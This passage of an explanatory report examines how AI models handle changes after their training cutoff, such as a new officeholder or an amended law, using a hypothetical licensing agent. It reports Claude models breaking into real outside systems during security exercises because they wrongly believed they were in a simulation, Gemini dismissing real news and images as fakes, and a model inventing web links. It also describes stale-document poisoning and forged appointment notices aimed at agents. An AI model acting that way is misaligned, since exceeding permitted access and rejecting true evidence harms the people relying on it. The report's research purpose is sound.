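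Finding the right source is now the main difficulty with ordinary news. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots between 9 and 22 February 2026. Each day, researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. The best three systems, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered between 93.7% and 95.6% of the questions correctly.

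That result is much better than the EBU study's, but the two tests are not directly comparable. The EBU's journalists judged whole written answers, and when the Stanford researchers asked for free responses instead of multiple choice, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found outdated answers when it asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. It reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to recognise that a policy had changed.

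The Stanford researchers classified all 1,497 wrong answers in their audit. In 38.8%, the chatbot had failed to find relevant enough material. In another 32.7%, it had found a different source on the same topic and answered from that. For example, a BBC article in Hindi put India's share of the world's merchant mariners at 7%, but one chatbot found an English-language industry website that gave 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. When the chatbots found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it.

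The equivalent error for an office would be finding a page about the right agency that dates from the previous Director's time. This could be more common for offices with little English coverage. The chatbots averaged 79.3% accuracy on questions from the Hindi service, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services, and they cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers also expect lower accuracy for outlets less prominent than the BBC.

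Assistants are also limited by which websites they can access. In the audit reported in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while three of the other chatbots almost never did. The BBC restricts automated collection of its pages, and the paper warns that models whose providers have more permissive arrangements with the BBC have a built-in advantage. A government website that blocks automated collection could likewise be missing from an assistant's results, even if officials update it the day an office changes hands.

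### Reading the page correctly

Sometimes a model receives the right page and still answers wrongly, as Copilot did about the Pope. BlindToChange includes a request for European heads of government who had trained as lawyers and built border barriers. Qwen3.7-Max found a Wikipedia passage stating that Viktor Orbán had been Hungary's prime minister "from 2010 to 2026", but it still recommended him and described him as prime minister since 2010. The newer fact here came from a page, whereas both names came from the model's weights in the conflicts that Hossain and colleagues studied.

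Models can also rely too heavily on a single page. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests whether one outdated document can make a model answer wrongly when it would otherwise have answered correctly. It collects 317 cases in which an official position changed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. One of the legal changes is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies under an earlier case, *Chevron*.

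The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then supplied a document supporting the old answer and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer. When they also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rate ranged from 17% to 91% across four open models and the four fields. It was lowest in software and highest in medicine. Stronger models were also affected. Given a single outdated document, GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had got right.

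Instructing the models to follow the document about doubled the rate at which outdated documents overturned their correct answers, from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model and from 30% to 66% for a Llama model. An agency can sensibly give this instruction because it knows that what the model learned in training is old and wants current documents to take precedence. Models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100% of trials. But under the same instruction, an old staff manual left in the agency's document collection can override the new rule that a newer model has learned.

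Putting dates on the documents helps only a little. For 50 of the changes, the researchers showed models the same old document twice, changing only the date on which the question was supposedly being asked. The document was still valid on the first date but had been replaced by the second. A model that used the dates correctly would give the old answer for the first date and the new one for the second, but with dates alone the models changed their answers only modestly.

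When the researchers explicitly gave the date the old position stopped applying, the largest Qwen model made all 50 switches. The largest Llama model made 47 when the date was in a sentence and 50 when it was in a small table. The smaller models improved less. A publication date shows when a document was written, but the model still has to work out whether the document applies today. A notice appointing a Director in 2021 may stay correct for five years and then become wrong the day the Director leaves office.

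Developers can also try to filter out old documents before the model reads them. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranks documents by date as well as relevance. It reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push outdated documents to the top.

A separate list of which documents are still in force could supply the missing end dates, but an incomplete list can make a model miss outdated documents it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check whether answers cited internet technical standards that newer ones had replaced. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when given only the texts, but just one when the researchers added a record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force. Warning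 the model that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections but also led to more false alarms.

### Orders that never mention the question

The licensing agent only receives orders to suspend licences, and nobody asks it who the Director is. Suppose the former Director sends an order in November. The agent should refuse it, although carrying it out would be right if the facts were still as they were in June. The order therefore meets the definition of an indirect probe. Asking the agent for the Director's name is a direct probe, and so is no better a test here than it was after knowledge editing.

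The former Director's message would probably also claim or imply that its sender is still the Director. In a related test, the Stanford audit changed one detail in a news question so that it rested on a false premise. Four leading chatbots had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but accuracy on the altered ones ranged from 19% for GPT-5 to 70% for Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the correct answer only 55% of the time. Similarly, an agent could notice something odd about an order and still execute it.

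An agency can remove the first two steps from the model's control. Phukan and colleagues consider telling an assistant to verify everything its answer relies on. They expect this to help but to take a lot of work, because the assistant must identify its assumptions and check each one for every candidate. The licensing agent's task is much easier because every suspension depends on the same two facts: who is Director and what the law requires. Ordinary software could look up both before each order reaches the model, whether or not the model would have searched.

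If the agency lets the model choose what to check, the model is more likely to miss a change in the law than a change of office. The models' advantage on ended terms seems to come from an expectation that officeholders change. BlindToChange didn't test amended statutes, but its results for deaths show that models seldom check a fact they don't expect to change. An agent might confirm the new Director's name every morning and never look up whether a suspension now needs the board's countersignature.

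Automatic lookups still have to find a current page and read it correctly, which may be harder for the licensing agency than the tests suggest. Every person in BlindToChange has an English Wikipedia article, and the BBC is among the easiest news sources to find. But the only public record of a licensing Director may be a page on the agency's own website that nobody has updated since September.

The finding about end dates suggests that the page should include the date the former Director left office. Whoever wrote the appointment notice couldn't have known the date of an unexpected departure, so somebody has to add it afterwards. Until then, the agent could look up the Director before following each order, find the official page, read it correctly and still obey the former Director.

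## Why a model may reject true news of a change

Even if the agency corrects its web page and the licensing agent reads it, the agent may treat the page as forged, fictional or part of a test. Perplexity's answer that reports of Maduro's capture were probably misinformation may have come from a poor search, but Google's Gemini 3 has rejected accurate evidence it already had.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release in November 2025. According to BusinessGhana, the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it would not accept that the date was 17 November 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. It replied that he was trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and listed supposed "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned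 it on, the model found the same news and wrote that its "internal clock was wrong."

Trusting a search tool over a user's screenshots is somewhat reasonable, because screenshots are easier to fake. But the model went beyond withholding judgement and claimed to see signs of forgery in real images.

A model may doubt true news even when it appears in search results. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), describes an example from Gemini 3.0 Pro. In February 2026, Kaufman asked who led the US Department of War, and the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. But where its reasoning covered search results that mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president, it included the line "That screams alternate reality or satire to me."

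Kaufman also asked about Vance hosting a show from the White House. In the model's reasoning, the search results were "almost certainly simulated", and the correct date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, was further evidence that the question was a test. By contrast, putting the date in the prompt helped the models that Hossain and colleagues studied.

Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer in the end, which fits Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect score on BlindToChange's direct questions. For someone asking a question, the main harm is probably wasted time and computing power. In one riskier case, Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and the model's reasoning treated this as a request for a forecast written as though it were news.

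An agent that edits records could do more damage, and users of Google's developer forum have reported worrying errors. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model attributed correct 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's computer. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, raoul complained that a model treated a 2026 date in a log as a bug. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, the model made up web links while working on a user's site, although the ordinary Gemini app found current ones. These individual complaints don't show how common the problem is, but a licensing agent with the same fault might treat the date on the new Director's appointment as a typing error and "correct" it.

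### Where the disbelief comes from

An old knowledge cutoff isn't enough to cause this behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* measured "date confusion" by giving models 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents from 2026, and counting how often a model expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026. Gemini 3 Flash showed the confusion, but Olmo 3, an open model whose training data also ended before 2026, did not.

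The researchers traced the difference largely to supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training set and trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different models' answers to them. The confusion persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1 or the models that had written Olmo's original examples.

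For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's answer or the original one mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to only those prompts got rid of the confusion, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. A developer may therefore need to show a model how to respond to a recent date, because without such examples it seems to revert to its earlier behavior.

Google's models may not be unusual in doubting the date. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post reported a quick test in which two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, doubted it, but not much more than Qwen3.5 did. Neither the comment nor the post covers Gemini 4, Google's current flagship, so it is unclear whether that model still has the problem.

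Disbelief about dates also fits a wider pattern, described in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (2026), in which large models can rely too heavily on their weights and reject outside evidence that contradicts them. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo et al., 2026) suggests that this could explain user reports of models rejecting the date or dramatic recent events even when their tools supply accurate information. It cites earlier findings that a model is more likely to use outside evidence when its initial confidence is low, and may keep to what it learned in training when the evidence seems too implausible. True news can seem implausible to a model whose training data lacks the two years of events that led up to it.

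### How far a report should change the estimate

Some doubt about a surprising report is reasonable, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much. Let *C* mean that the office has changed hands since the cutoff, and *R* that the agent has received a report of a change:

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\neg C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \neg C)}$$

The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds of a change after the agent has seen the report. They equal the odds before the report, called the prior odds, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the report if the change is real, divided by its probability if the change is not real.

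The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose Directors serve four years on average and are equally likely to leave at any time. The chance of at least one change in the 18 months since a model's cutoff is then

$$1 - e^{-1.5/4} \approx 0.31$$

Suppose also that a real change would produce a report like this one 95% of the time, while an error or a forgery would produce it 1% of the time if nothing had changed. The likelihood ratio is then 95. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.31 to 0.69, or about 0.45, by 95 gives posterior odds of about 43 to 1, so the agent should be about 98% confident that the Director has changed.

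A model that assumes the present is about two weeks after its cutoff starts with a much lower chance of a change, 1%, and the same report raises it to only 49%. Both models give the report the same weight and differ only in the date they assume, so a model can reason soundly and still disbelieve a true report because it has the date wrong.

If forgeries are common, even a model with the right date should treat a report of a change with caution. If a false report would turn up 30% of the time when nothing had changed, the ratio drops to about 3.2, and the model that allows for 18 months assigns the change a probability of only 59%. The table also includes the licensing agent, which by mid-November is about four and a half months past its cutoff.

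| Time the model assumes has passed | Chance of a change before the report | After the report, forgeries rare (ratio 95) | After the report, forgeries common (ratio 3.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 months | 31% | 98% | 59% |
| Four and a half months | 9% | 90% | 24% |
| Two weeks | 1% | 49% | 3% |

Stating the date in the prompt should move a model up the table if the model uses it, but some models don't even repeat the date reliably. In tests by van Adrichem and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B named the year in its prompt for only 29.6% of the target years, although most of those years were decades or centuries away.

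More evidence would normally correct a low starting estimate. A second, independent report with a ratio of 95 would take the most sceptical model in the table from 49% to about 99%. But a model that suspects it is in a simulation can explain every report that way, so it has less reason to treat them as independent.

Suppose the model assigns a 1% chance to someone having staged its surroundings to show a change that never happened. Reports would all agree whether the change was staged or real, so reading more of them doesn't help the model tell which it was. If the model also starts with a 1% chance that the change is real, that probability levels off near 50% however many reports it reads, whereas a starting chance of 31% would rise to about 97%. This may be what happened in Kaufman's examples, where the model's reasoning treated further details of the real world as part of its hypothetical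 one.

Models' measured behaviour also departs from Bayes' rule. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that the more changeable a fact was, the harder it was to persuade a model with new text, and that changeability predicted resistance better than the fact's popularity did. Under Bayes' rule, a model should need less evidence to accept a new value for a changeable fact, such as who holds an office, because the fact is more likely to have changed since the cutoff.

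Models can also act on a false belief that their surroundings are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines cases, unrelated to knowledge cutoffs, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. One internal research model tested whether the internet it had reached was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and carried on until it recognised the mistake and stopped.

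The evidence is less clear for another model in the assessment, Claude Mythos 5, which said it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic questions whether that belief was entirely genuine. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. This suggests having a fresh copy of the model assess an appointment notice without the long history of a task in progress, though the assessment didn't test this on appointments.

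### What the calendar can add

The simple formula in the example treats a Director in the first month of a term like one in the last. A model can do better if it knows when the term began and how long such terms usually last.

In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small language models to predict how long a fact would remain true. A question-answering system could then lower its confidence in an answer once that time had passed. The answers to 48% of the questions in their test set changed between 2018 and 2021.

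For time-dependent facts taken from real search queries, the predictions came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for a baseline that always predicted the average. The method also cut calibration error, the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy, by 50 to 60%. Predictions accurate to within three years are still too coarse for an office with a four-year term.

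Zhang and Choi left start dates out of their main method for simplicity, but they noted how to include them. If an answer became true at time $t_s$ and lasts for a duration $d$, it has lapsed by the time of the question, $t_q$, when

$$t_s + d < t_q$$

For an office with a fixed term, the model can get $d$ from the law instead of estimating it. Suppose the statute limits the Director to a single four-year term, and the Director named in the training data took office in September four years ago. In November, the licensing agent could infer from the date alone that this person's term is over. Its starting estimate of a change would be close to 100% instead of 9%, and it would have good reason to question the former Director's next order before reading any news.

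The inference is weaker where the officeholder can win another term, and it can't predict an early resignation. It also can't predict the October amendment, unless the legislature had set the amendment's starting date before the cutoff. Most importantly, the calendar doesn't show who the successor is. An agent that expects a new Director in September has reason to believe that someone has taken over, but not that the new Director is the person now sending it orders.

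### Impostors and removed officeholders

If the licensing agent readily accepts news of a change, a stranger can send it a forged notice of appointment and then order it to suspend licences. But if the agent resists such news, a removed Director can stay in control by dismissing the real notice as a fake.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) separately measures how often a model keeps a correct answer from trained memory when it receives conflicting evidence (the "stubborn rate") and how often it corrects a wrong answer when it receives evidence for the right one (the "persuasion rate"). An agency needs a high stubborn rate when an impostor writes and a high persuasion rate when the Director really has changed. A model that simply believes more of what it reads will have a higher persuasion rate but probably a lower stubborn rate.

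Training can make a model too ready to believe what its prompt says. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a model that would accept any statement in a marked part of its prompt, because safety researchers sometimes need a model to hold a false belief during a test. They measured how often a small model, Qwen3-8B, acted on a false statement without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. After training on documents about 10,000 invented facts, it did so 86% of the time for facts it had not seen in training.

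The original model's low rate doesn't mean that it rejected everything else. It sometimes went along with a planted fact but almost always said where the fact came from, which is useful when other people have to check an agent's work. When the original model processed a planted falsehood, words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in its activations. After training, they showed up no more than they did for true facts. Training a model to believe its prompt may therefore remove a signal that could have exposed an impostor.

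Sutradhar and Roger found that the effect was weaker when users pushed back and for events after the cutoff, which the model more often attributed to the prompt. In one example, though, the trained model dismissed the true account as outdated. An agent that had accepted a forged notice might dismiss the rightful Director's name in the same way.

A model often can't judge a report of a new appointment by its content. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model assessed 800 false claims about eight events after its cutoff and stated its basis for each verdict. For events such as the Paris Olympics, it reported no reliable basis for 55 to 63% of the claims. The share was 17% for the 2024 World Economic Forum, because conspiracy theories about the Forum were already circulating before the cutoff. These figures rely on the model's own account of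 its reasons, but a forged notice about a little-known licensing Director would probably resemble the Olympics claims, with nothing the model learned in training to contradict it.

*DenialRAG* (2026) notes that models often follow a retrieved text over what they learned in training if the text is coherent and sounds authoritative. This helps them accept fresh news but also makes them easier to deceive. The paper adds that stronger or newer models may resist more because they check a text against what they already know. For a change after the cutoff, this check makes a model more likely to reject a true report, because the report contradicts what the model learned.

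An agency can choose how much confidence the agent needs before it accepts a new Director, according to which mistake would be worse. The agent should accept the change when

$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\neg C \mid R)} > \frac{\text{cost of obeying an impostor}}{\text{cost of turning away the rightful Director}}$$

If obeying an impostor would be ten times as harmful as rejecting the real Director, the agent needs odds of more than 10 to 1, or about 91% confidence, that a report is true before accepting it. In the invented example, the licensing agent reaches only 90% confidence after a true report, so it would reject the real Director. Where forgeries are common, none of the models in the table would accept any new Director based on one report.

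Lowering the threshold would let in the rightful Director but also more impostors. To reduce both errors, the agency needs evidence that is much harder to produce when the change is false, such as a notice with a digital signature that proves its origin.

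## How models apply repealed or amended law, and what corrects it

An agent may still need a statute's old wording after the statute changes, because that wording often still governs events that happened before the change. The agent then has to work out which wording applies to the case in front of it. A change of Director is simpler, because the agent can stop obeying the old Director once it has accepted a genuine notice of the new one.

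### The dates of a legal provision

A provision often enters into force months after a legislature enacts it, and sometimes it starts to apply later still. The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in April 2016, and it entered into force that May, but nobody had to comply with it until 25 May 2018.

Some provisions also change very often. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, collected 32,436 versions of French tax provisions, dated from 1938 to 2031. Some dates are in the future because the legislature has already passed changes that take effect years from now. One article, on tax-exempt income, has had 94 versions.

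As a rule, the law in force when the relevant events happened governs them, even if a court hears the case years later. Suppose version *v* of a provision is in force from date $s_v$ until date $e_v$. For events on date *t*, the version in force is the one for which

$$s_v \le t < e_v$$

A model applies superseded law if it uses a version that had already ended at time $t$ ($e_v \le t$). The licensing agency's agent would do this if it suspended a licence in November without the board's countersignature. A model applies new law to old facts if it uses a version that had not yet begun ($s_v > t$). The agent would do this if it treated an August suspension as void because the board never countersigned it.

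Correcting one error can cause the other. If the agency gives the agent only today's statutes, the agent will ask for the board's countersignature in November, but it will lack the text under which the August suspension is valid.

### A German test of both errors

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested models for both errors with 312 questions on German law. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the questions from successive versions of provisions in six statutes, including the civil, criminal procedure and building codes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer then reviewed 697 candidates and rejected those where the change was only editorial, where both versions led to the same result, or where the model's answer contained legal errors.

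Of the 312 questions, 115 depend on amendments that took effect after 1 November 2024, too late to be in the training data of the two models that answered them, ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one of these questions, a landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. Ten days later the tenant objects by email on grounds of hardship, and the landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a letter signed by hand. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a written objection until the end of 2024, but since 1 January 2025 it has required only "text form", which an email satisfies. The objection is therefore valid, but a model trained only on the old wording will treat it as invalid.

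The other 197 questions concern events before an amendment. In one, a police officer orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking a judge, although one is available. The order was unlawful at the time, but the police have been able to order such tests themselves since 24 August 2017, so a model that applies the current code gets the case wrong. Of these questions, 84 require several provisions, at least one in an earlier version. ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered this group.

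Each model answered from trained memory, with web search, and with two forms of retrieval that filter the law by date. The tenancy case below shows how the filter works.

1. A simple text pattern finds the date of the events in the question, here February 2025.
2. The model names the statute that applies, here the Civil Code.
3. Software discards every version that was not in force on that date, including the 2024 wording of section 574b.
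4. The system searches the versions that remain. One form finds the six passages closest in meaning to the question and fetches the full sections they come from. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it pick the sections.
5. The model reads those sections and answers.

If the tenant had sent the same email in February 2024, the software would have discarded the new wording instead, and the model would have read the text that favours the landlord.

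The table shows the percentage of answers whose conclusion was fully correct.

| Questions | Model | Trained memory | Web search | Date filter, search by meaning | Date filter, table of contents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amended after the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Amended after the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3 | 63.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| Older facts, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6 | 46.9 | 72.6 | 72.6 |
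| Older facts, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4 | 63.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |
| Older facts, one provision | DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 39.8 | 50.4 | 44.2 |
| Older facts, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 57.1 | 61.9 |
| Older facts, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.2 | 64.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Older facts, several provisions | DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.4 | 29.8 | 39.3 | 45.2 |

The date filter beat both alternatives in every row. But the share of correct conclusions overstates how well the models did, because many of the questions have only two possible answers and a guess is right half the time. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion from memory in 40% of cases, but its legal reasoning was fully correct in none of them. The date filter improved its choice of law more than its reasoning. With the filter, it applied the right version of the law in about three quarters of cases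 and reasoned fully correctly in just under half.

The scores from memory are probably too low. The models had instructions to answer only from the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, but in this setting they received no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of its 115 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of 113 in the single-provision group. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused, so refusals did not lower its 40% score.

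Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. Cymbler and colleagues object to using models as markers because they may share the bias they are supposed to detect, and accept an outdated figure that matches their own memory. The German team checked for such errors by having a legal expert independently score 192 of the answers. The expert's and the model's scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85, but agreed least on questions about older facts.

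### Why the filter does better than web search

Web search helped the two Claude models a lot and the others little or not at all. ChatGPT-5.1 and the Claude models could decide whether to search, so some of the difference may come from models failing to search, as assistants also do when an office has changed hands. For DeepSeek, by contrast, the researchers' software ran the search and put the results in the prompt.

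When models used web search, they scored 0.20 to 0.24 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, on events before 30 October 2014 than on later ones. There was no significant difference in the other settings. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines favouring recent pages and so returning the current statute even when the question is about an old one.

Cymbler and colleagues point out that successive versions of an article often differ by a single rate or threshold. A system that searches by meaning treats them as almost the same text and has no basis for ranking the right one first, so a better search engine would not necessarily help. The filter removes the wrong versions before the search begins. When the German team took the filter out and kept the rest of the system, accuracy dropped substantially. Which of the two search methods they used made no significant difference on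 the questions about recent amendments.

The French tax study more cleanly isolates the effect of which version of the law a model reads. Each of its 209 questions asks for a figure, such as a threshold or an allowance, on a particular date. Eleven models averaged 3.0% from memory and 2.7% when they could read the current text of the right article. They averaged 98.3% with a system that found the article and chose the version by date.

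The two low figures mostly result from how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped any question that a model had answered from memory in one of four attempts, and any whose answer still appeared in the current text, with a single exception. The study therefore can't show how often the error occurs in practice. The 98.3% is more informative because all eleven models, including fairly small ones, passed 95% once they had the right version. The German scores are lower, probably because looking up a figure is easier than arguing a case.

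Models have occasionally ignored an amendment even when given the new text. *BLT* (2023) made small changes to sections of the US Code, gave models the altered text and asked them to quote a subsection. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording, presumably from memory, in 17 of 1,000 cases. The French results suggest this is no longer a large problem for such questions.

### When models prefer the newer law

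Models often name the previous officeholder when asked who holds an office. With statutes they can make the opposite error and apply the newer law where an older one governs. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, used 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply those statutes to many earlier events. For example, a court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 might have to apply the law in force in 2016.

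The researchers gave nine models the facts and the plaintiff's claims from samples of these judgments and asked which provisions applied. They took all the provisions that the model or the court cited and scored the share that both cited in the same version. Every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the Civil Code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. Depending on the model, 69 to 94% of the errors came from applying the Code where the court had used an earlier statute.

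These scores understate the models' knowledge of the law. The models correctly identified whether a provision came from the Code or an older statute at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between the two. But they failed to use this knowledge when given the facts of a case.

A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law was retroactive helped considerably, even though it gave no rule for choosing the version of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases rose from about 0.14 to about 0.5, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.24 to 0.42 at high reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 improved only to about 0.1. Without the reminder, more reasoning didn't reliably help, and one Qwen model's score fell from 0.29 to 0.02 when the researchers switched its reasoning mode on. An agency shouldn't rely on such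 a reminder, but it should include one in its agent's instructions because adding it takes almost no effort.

The preference for new law fits Hossain and colleagues' suggestion that a model favours what it has seen most often in training. The Civil Code had been in force for years by the time these models were trained, and Cymbler and colleagues argue that recent training text concentrates on current law. A model might therefore miss last month's amendment and apply the law it replaced, but also apply new law to a ten-year-old contract that the old law still governs. But the evidence for a general preference for new law is mixed. Prior and colleagues found a clear preference only with web search, and the Civil Code is an unusually prominent change.

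Recognising a version of a law is also easier for models than recalling it. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the name of a Chinese statute and a date, and asked which version was in force. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 60.6%. Several of the same models put the events of a case in order with about 98% accuracy, so the difficulty isn't with dates in general.

Thinking before answering raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 67% to 91% when the question named a version of a law and asked only whether it was in force on a given date. When the model had to name the version itself, its accuracy went from 60.0% to 58.6%. Reasoning probably can't recover a date the model never learned well, so it makes sense to give the model a list of versions.

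### What the wrong version costs

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that half cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed. For the Supreme Court, the share was 67%. An agent that learns from past decisions or reviews them will therefore often encounter outdated provisions.

To measure how the version of a law affects answers, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the exact sections a court had relied on, once in the wording in force on the day of the decision and once in the current wording. A panel of three other models graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the scale that Thai bar examiners use.

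| What happened to the law after the decision | Average points lost by reading the current text |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.01 |
| The legislature changed the wording but not the rule | 0.00 |
| The legislature changed the rule | 0.45 |
| The legislature repealed the provision | 0.79 |

One case concerns an insured woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund, but in 2014 the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the law did not list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. When given the text in force at the time of the ruling, a model reached the same result as the court, but it awarded the sister the money when given the current text.

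A loss of less than one point out of ten matters for these models because they were weak to begin with. None averaged more than 5.8 even with the right text, and the strongest of them lost the most, up to 1.35 points on repealed law. The researchers tested the leading commercial models only with the law in force at the time, so the effect of outdated law on their scores is unknown. Claude Fable 5.1, the best of them, scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it could search the law in force on the decision date.

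The error is also hard to spot from the citations. When a rule had changed, the models cited nearly the same section numbers whichever version of the text they had read, so a supervisor who checked only that the cited section exists and covers the right subject would find nothing wrong.

The researchers then let the 13 models search for the law themselves, with and without a date filter. The filter recovered 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law, less than the models gained from receiving the right sections directly. The search found the court's sections only 48% of the time with the filter and 40% without it. Models that rarely or never used the search tool gained nothing. The licensing agency can avoid this loss by having software supply the provisions each time, because its agent needs the same few for every suspension.

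### Where the old versions come from

A date filter needs a collection that holds every version of a law with its dates. France's official legal database can return the complete history of an article, with start and end dates for each version, and Cymbler and colleagues built their system on it. Britain, Australia and Canada also publish statutes as they stood on past dates.

Germany has no official machine-readable archive of earlier versions of its statutes. Prior and colleagues took their old versions from buzer.de, a private website with unofficial texts. The government's site, Gesetze im Internet ("Laws on the Internet"), offers consolidated texts, meaning statutes with all their amendments worked in, but only the current versions. The official gazette has published the amendments since 1949, though only as instructions for changing the text.

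Even a government's official text of a law can be out of date. Prior, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*, found that changes to Germany's act on data protection in telecommunications, in effect since 14 May 2024, were still missing from the official consolidated text on 30 July 2025. An agent that relied on the government's website during those 14 months would have applied superseded law.

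Courts have also applied outdated law without using AI. In October 2019 an appeal court in Baden-Württemberg banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium because of the noise. It relied on limits that a revised regulation had raised by five decibels in September 2017.

A language model could in principle update a law's text by carrying out the amending instructions in the gazette. Some are simple, such as replacing "3,000" with "5,000" in a rule about volunteer board members. Others depend on earlier ones. If one amendment inserts a sentence about damage above 10,000 euros and the next changes that sentence, a model that gets the insertion wrong won't have the right sentence to change.

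The consolidation study tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on 908 changes to provisions in four German codes. The model's text matched the official version exactly 50.3% of the time. The rate was highest for the criminal code, at 75.9%, and lowest for the income tax act, at 30.2%. For 117 chains of amendments, averaging 2.8 amendments each, the rate was 20.5%. If each step had an independent 50.3% chance of success, about 15% of such chains would be correct, so the lower rate is roughly what accumulating errors would produce.

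Standard measures of similarity gave much higher scores, at 93 to 99% for closeness of meaning. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the texts that didn't match exactly. About half the errors were cosmetic or had limited effect, but 36 changed the substance of the provision and 12 affected important rights or powers, for example by turning "may" into "must". Most of the errors would have been quick to fix once found.

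GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and a current one would very likely do better. Some of the errors also came from the gazette's PDF files, because the software often scrambled their columns, and this affected the income tax results most. File format may matter more than the choice of model. Prior and colleagues note that a Japanese system from 2008 reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files with only sixteen text patterns, while a similar approach to Greek PDFs reached 59.4% after manual corrections. A government that wants reliable consolidated texts could start by publishing its amendments in a form that software can read.

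### What the filter cannot correct

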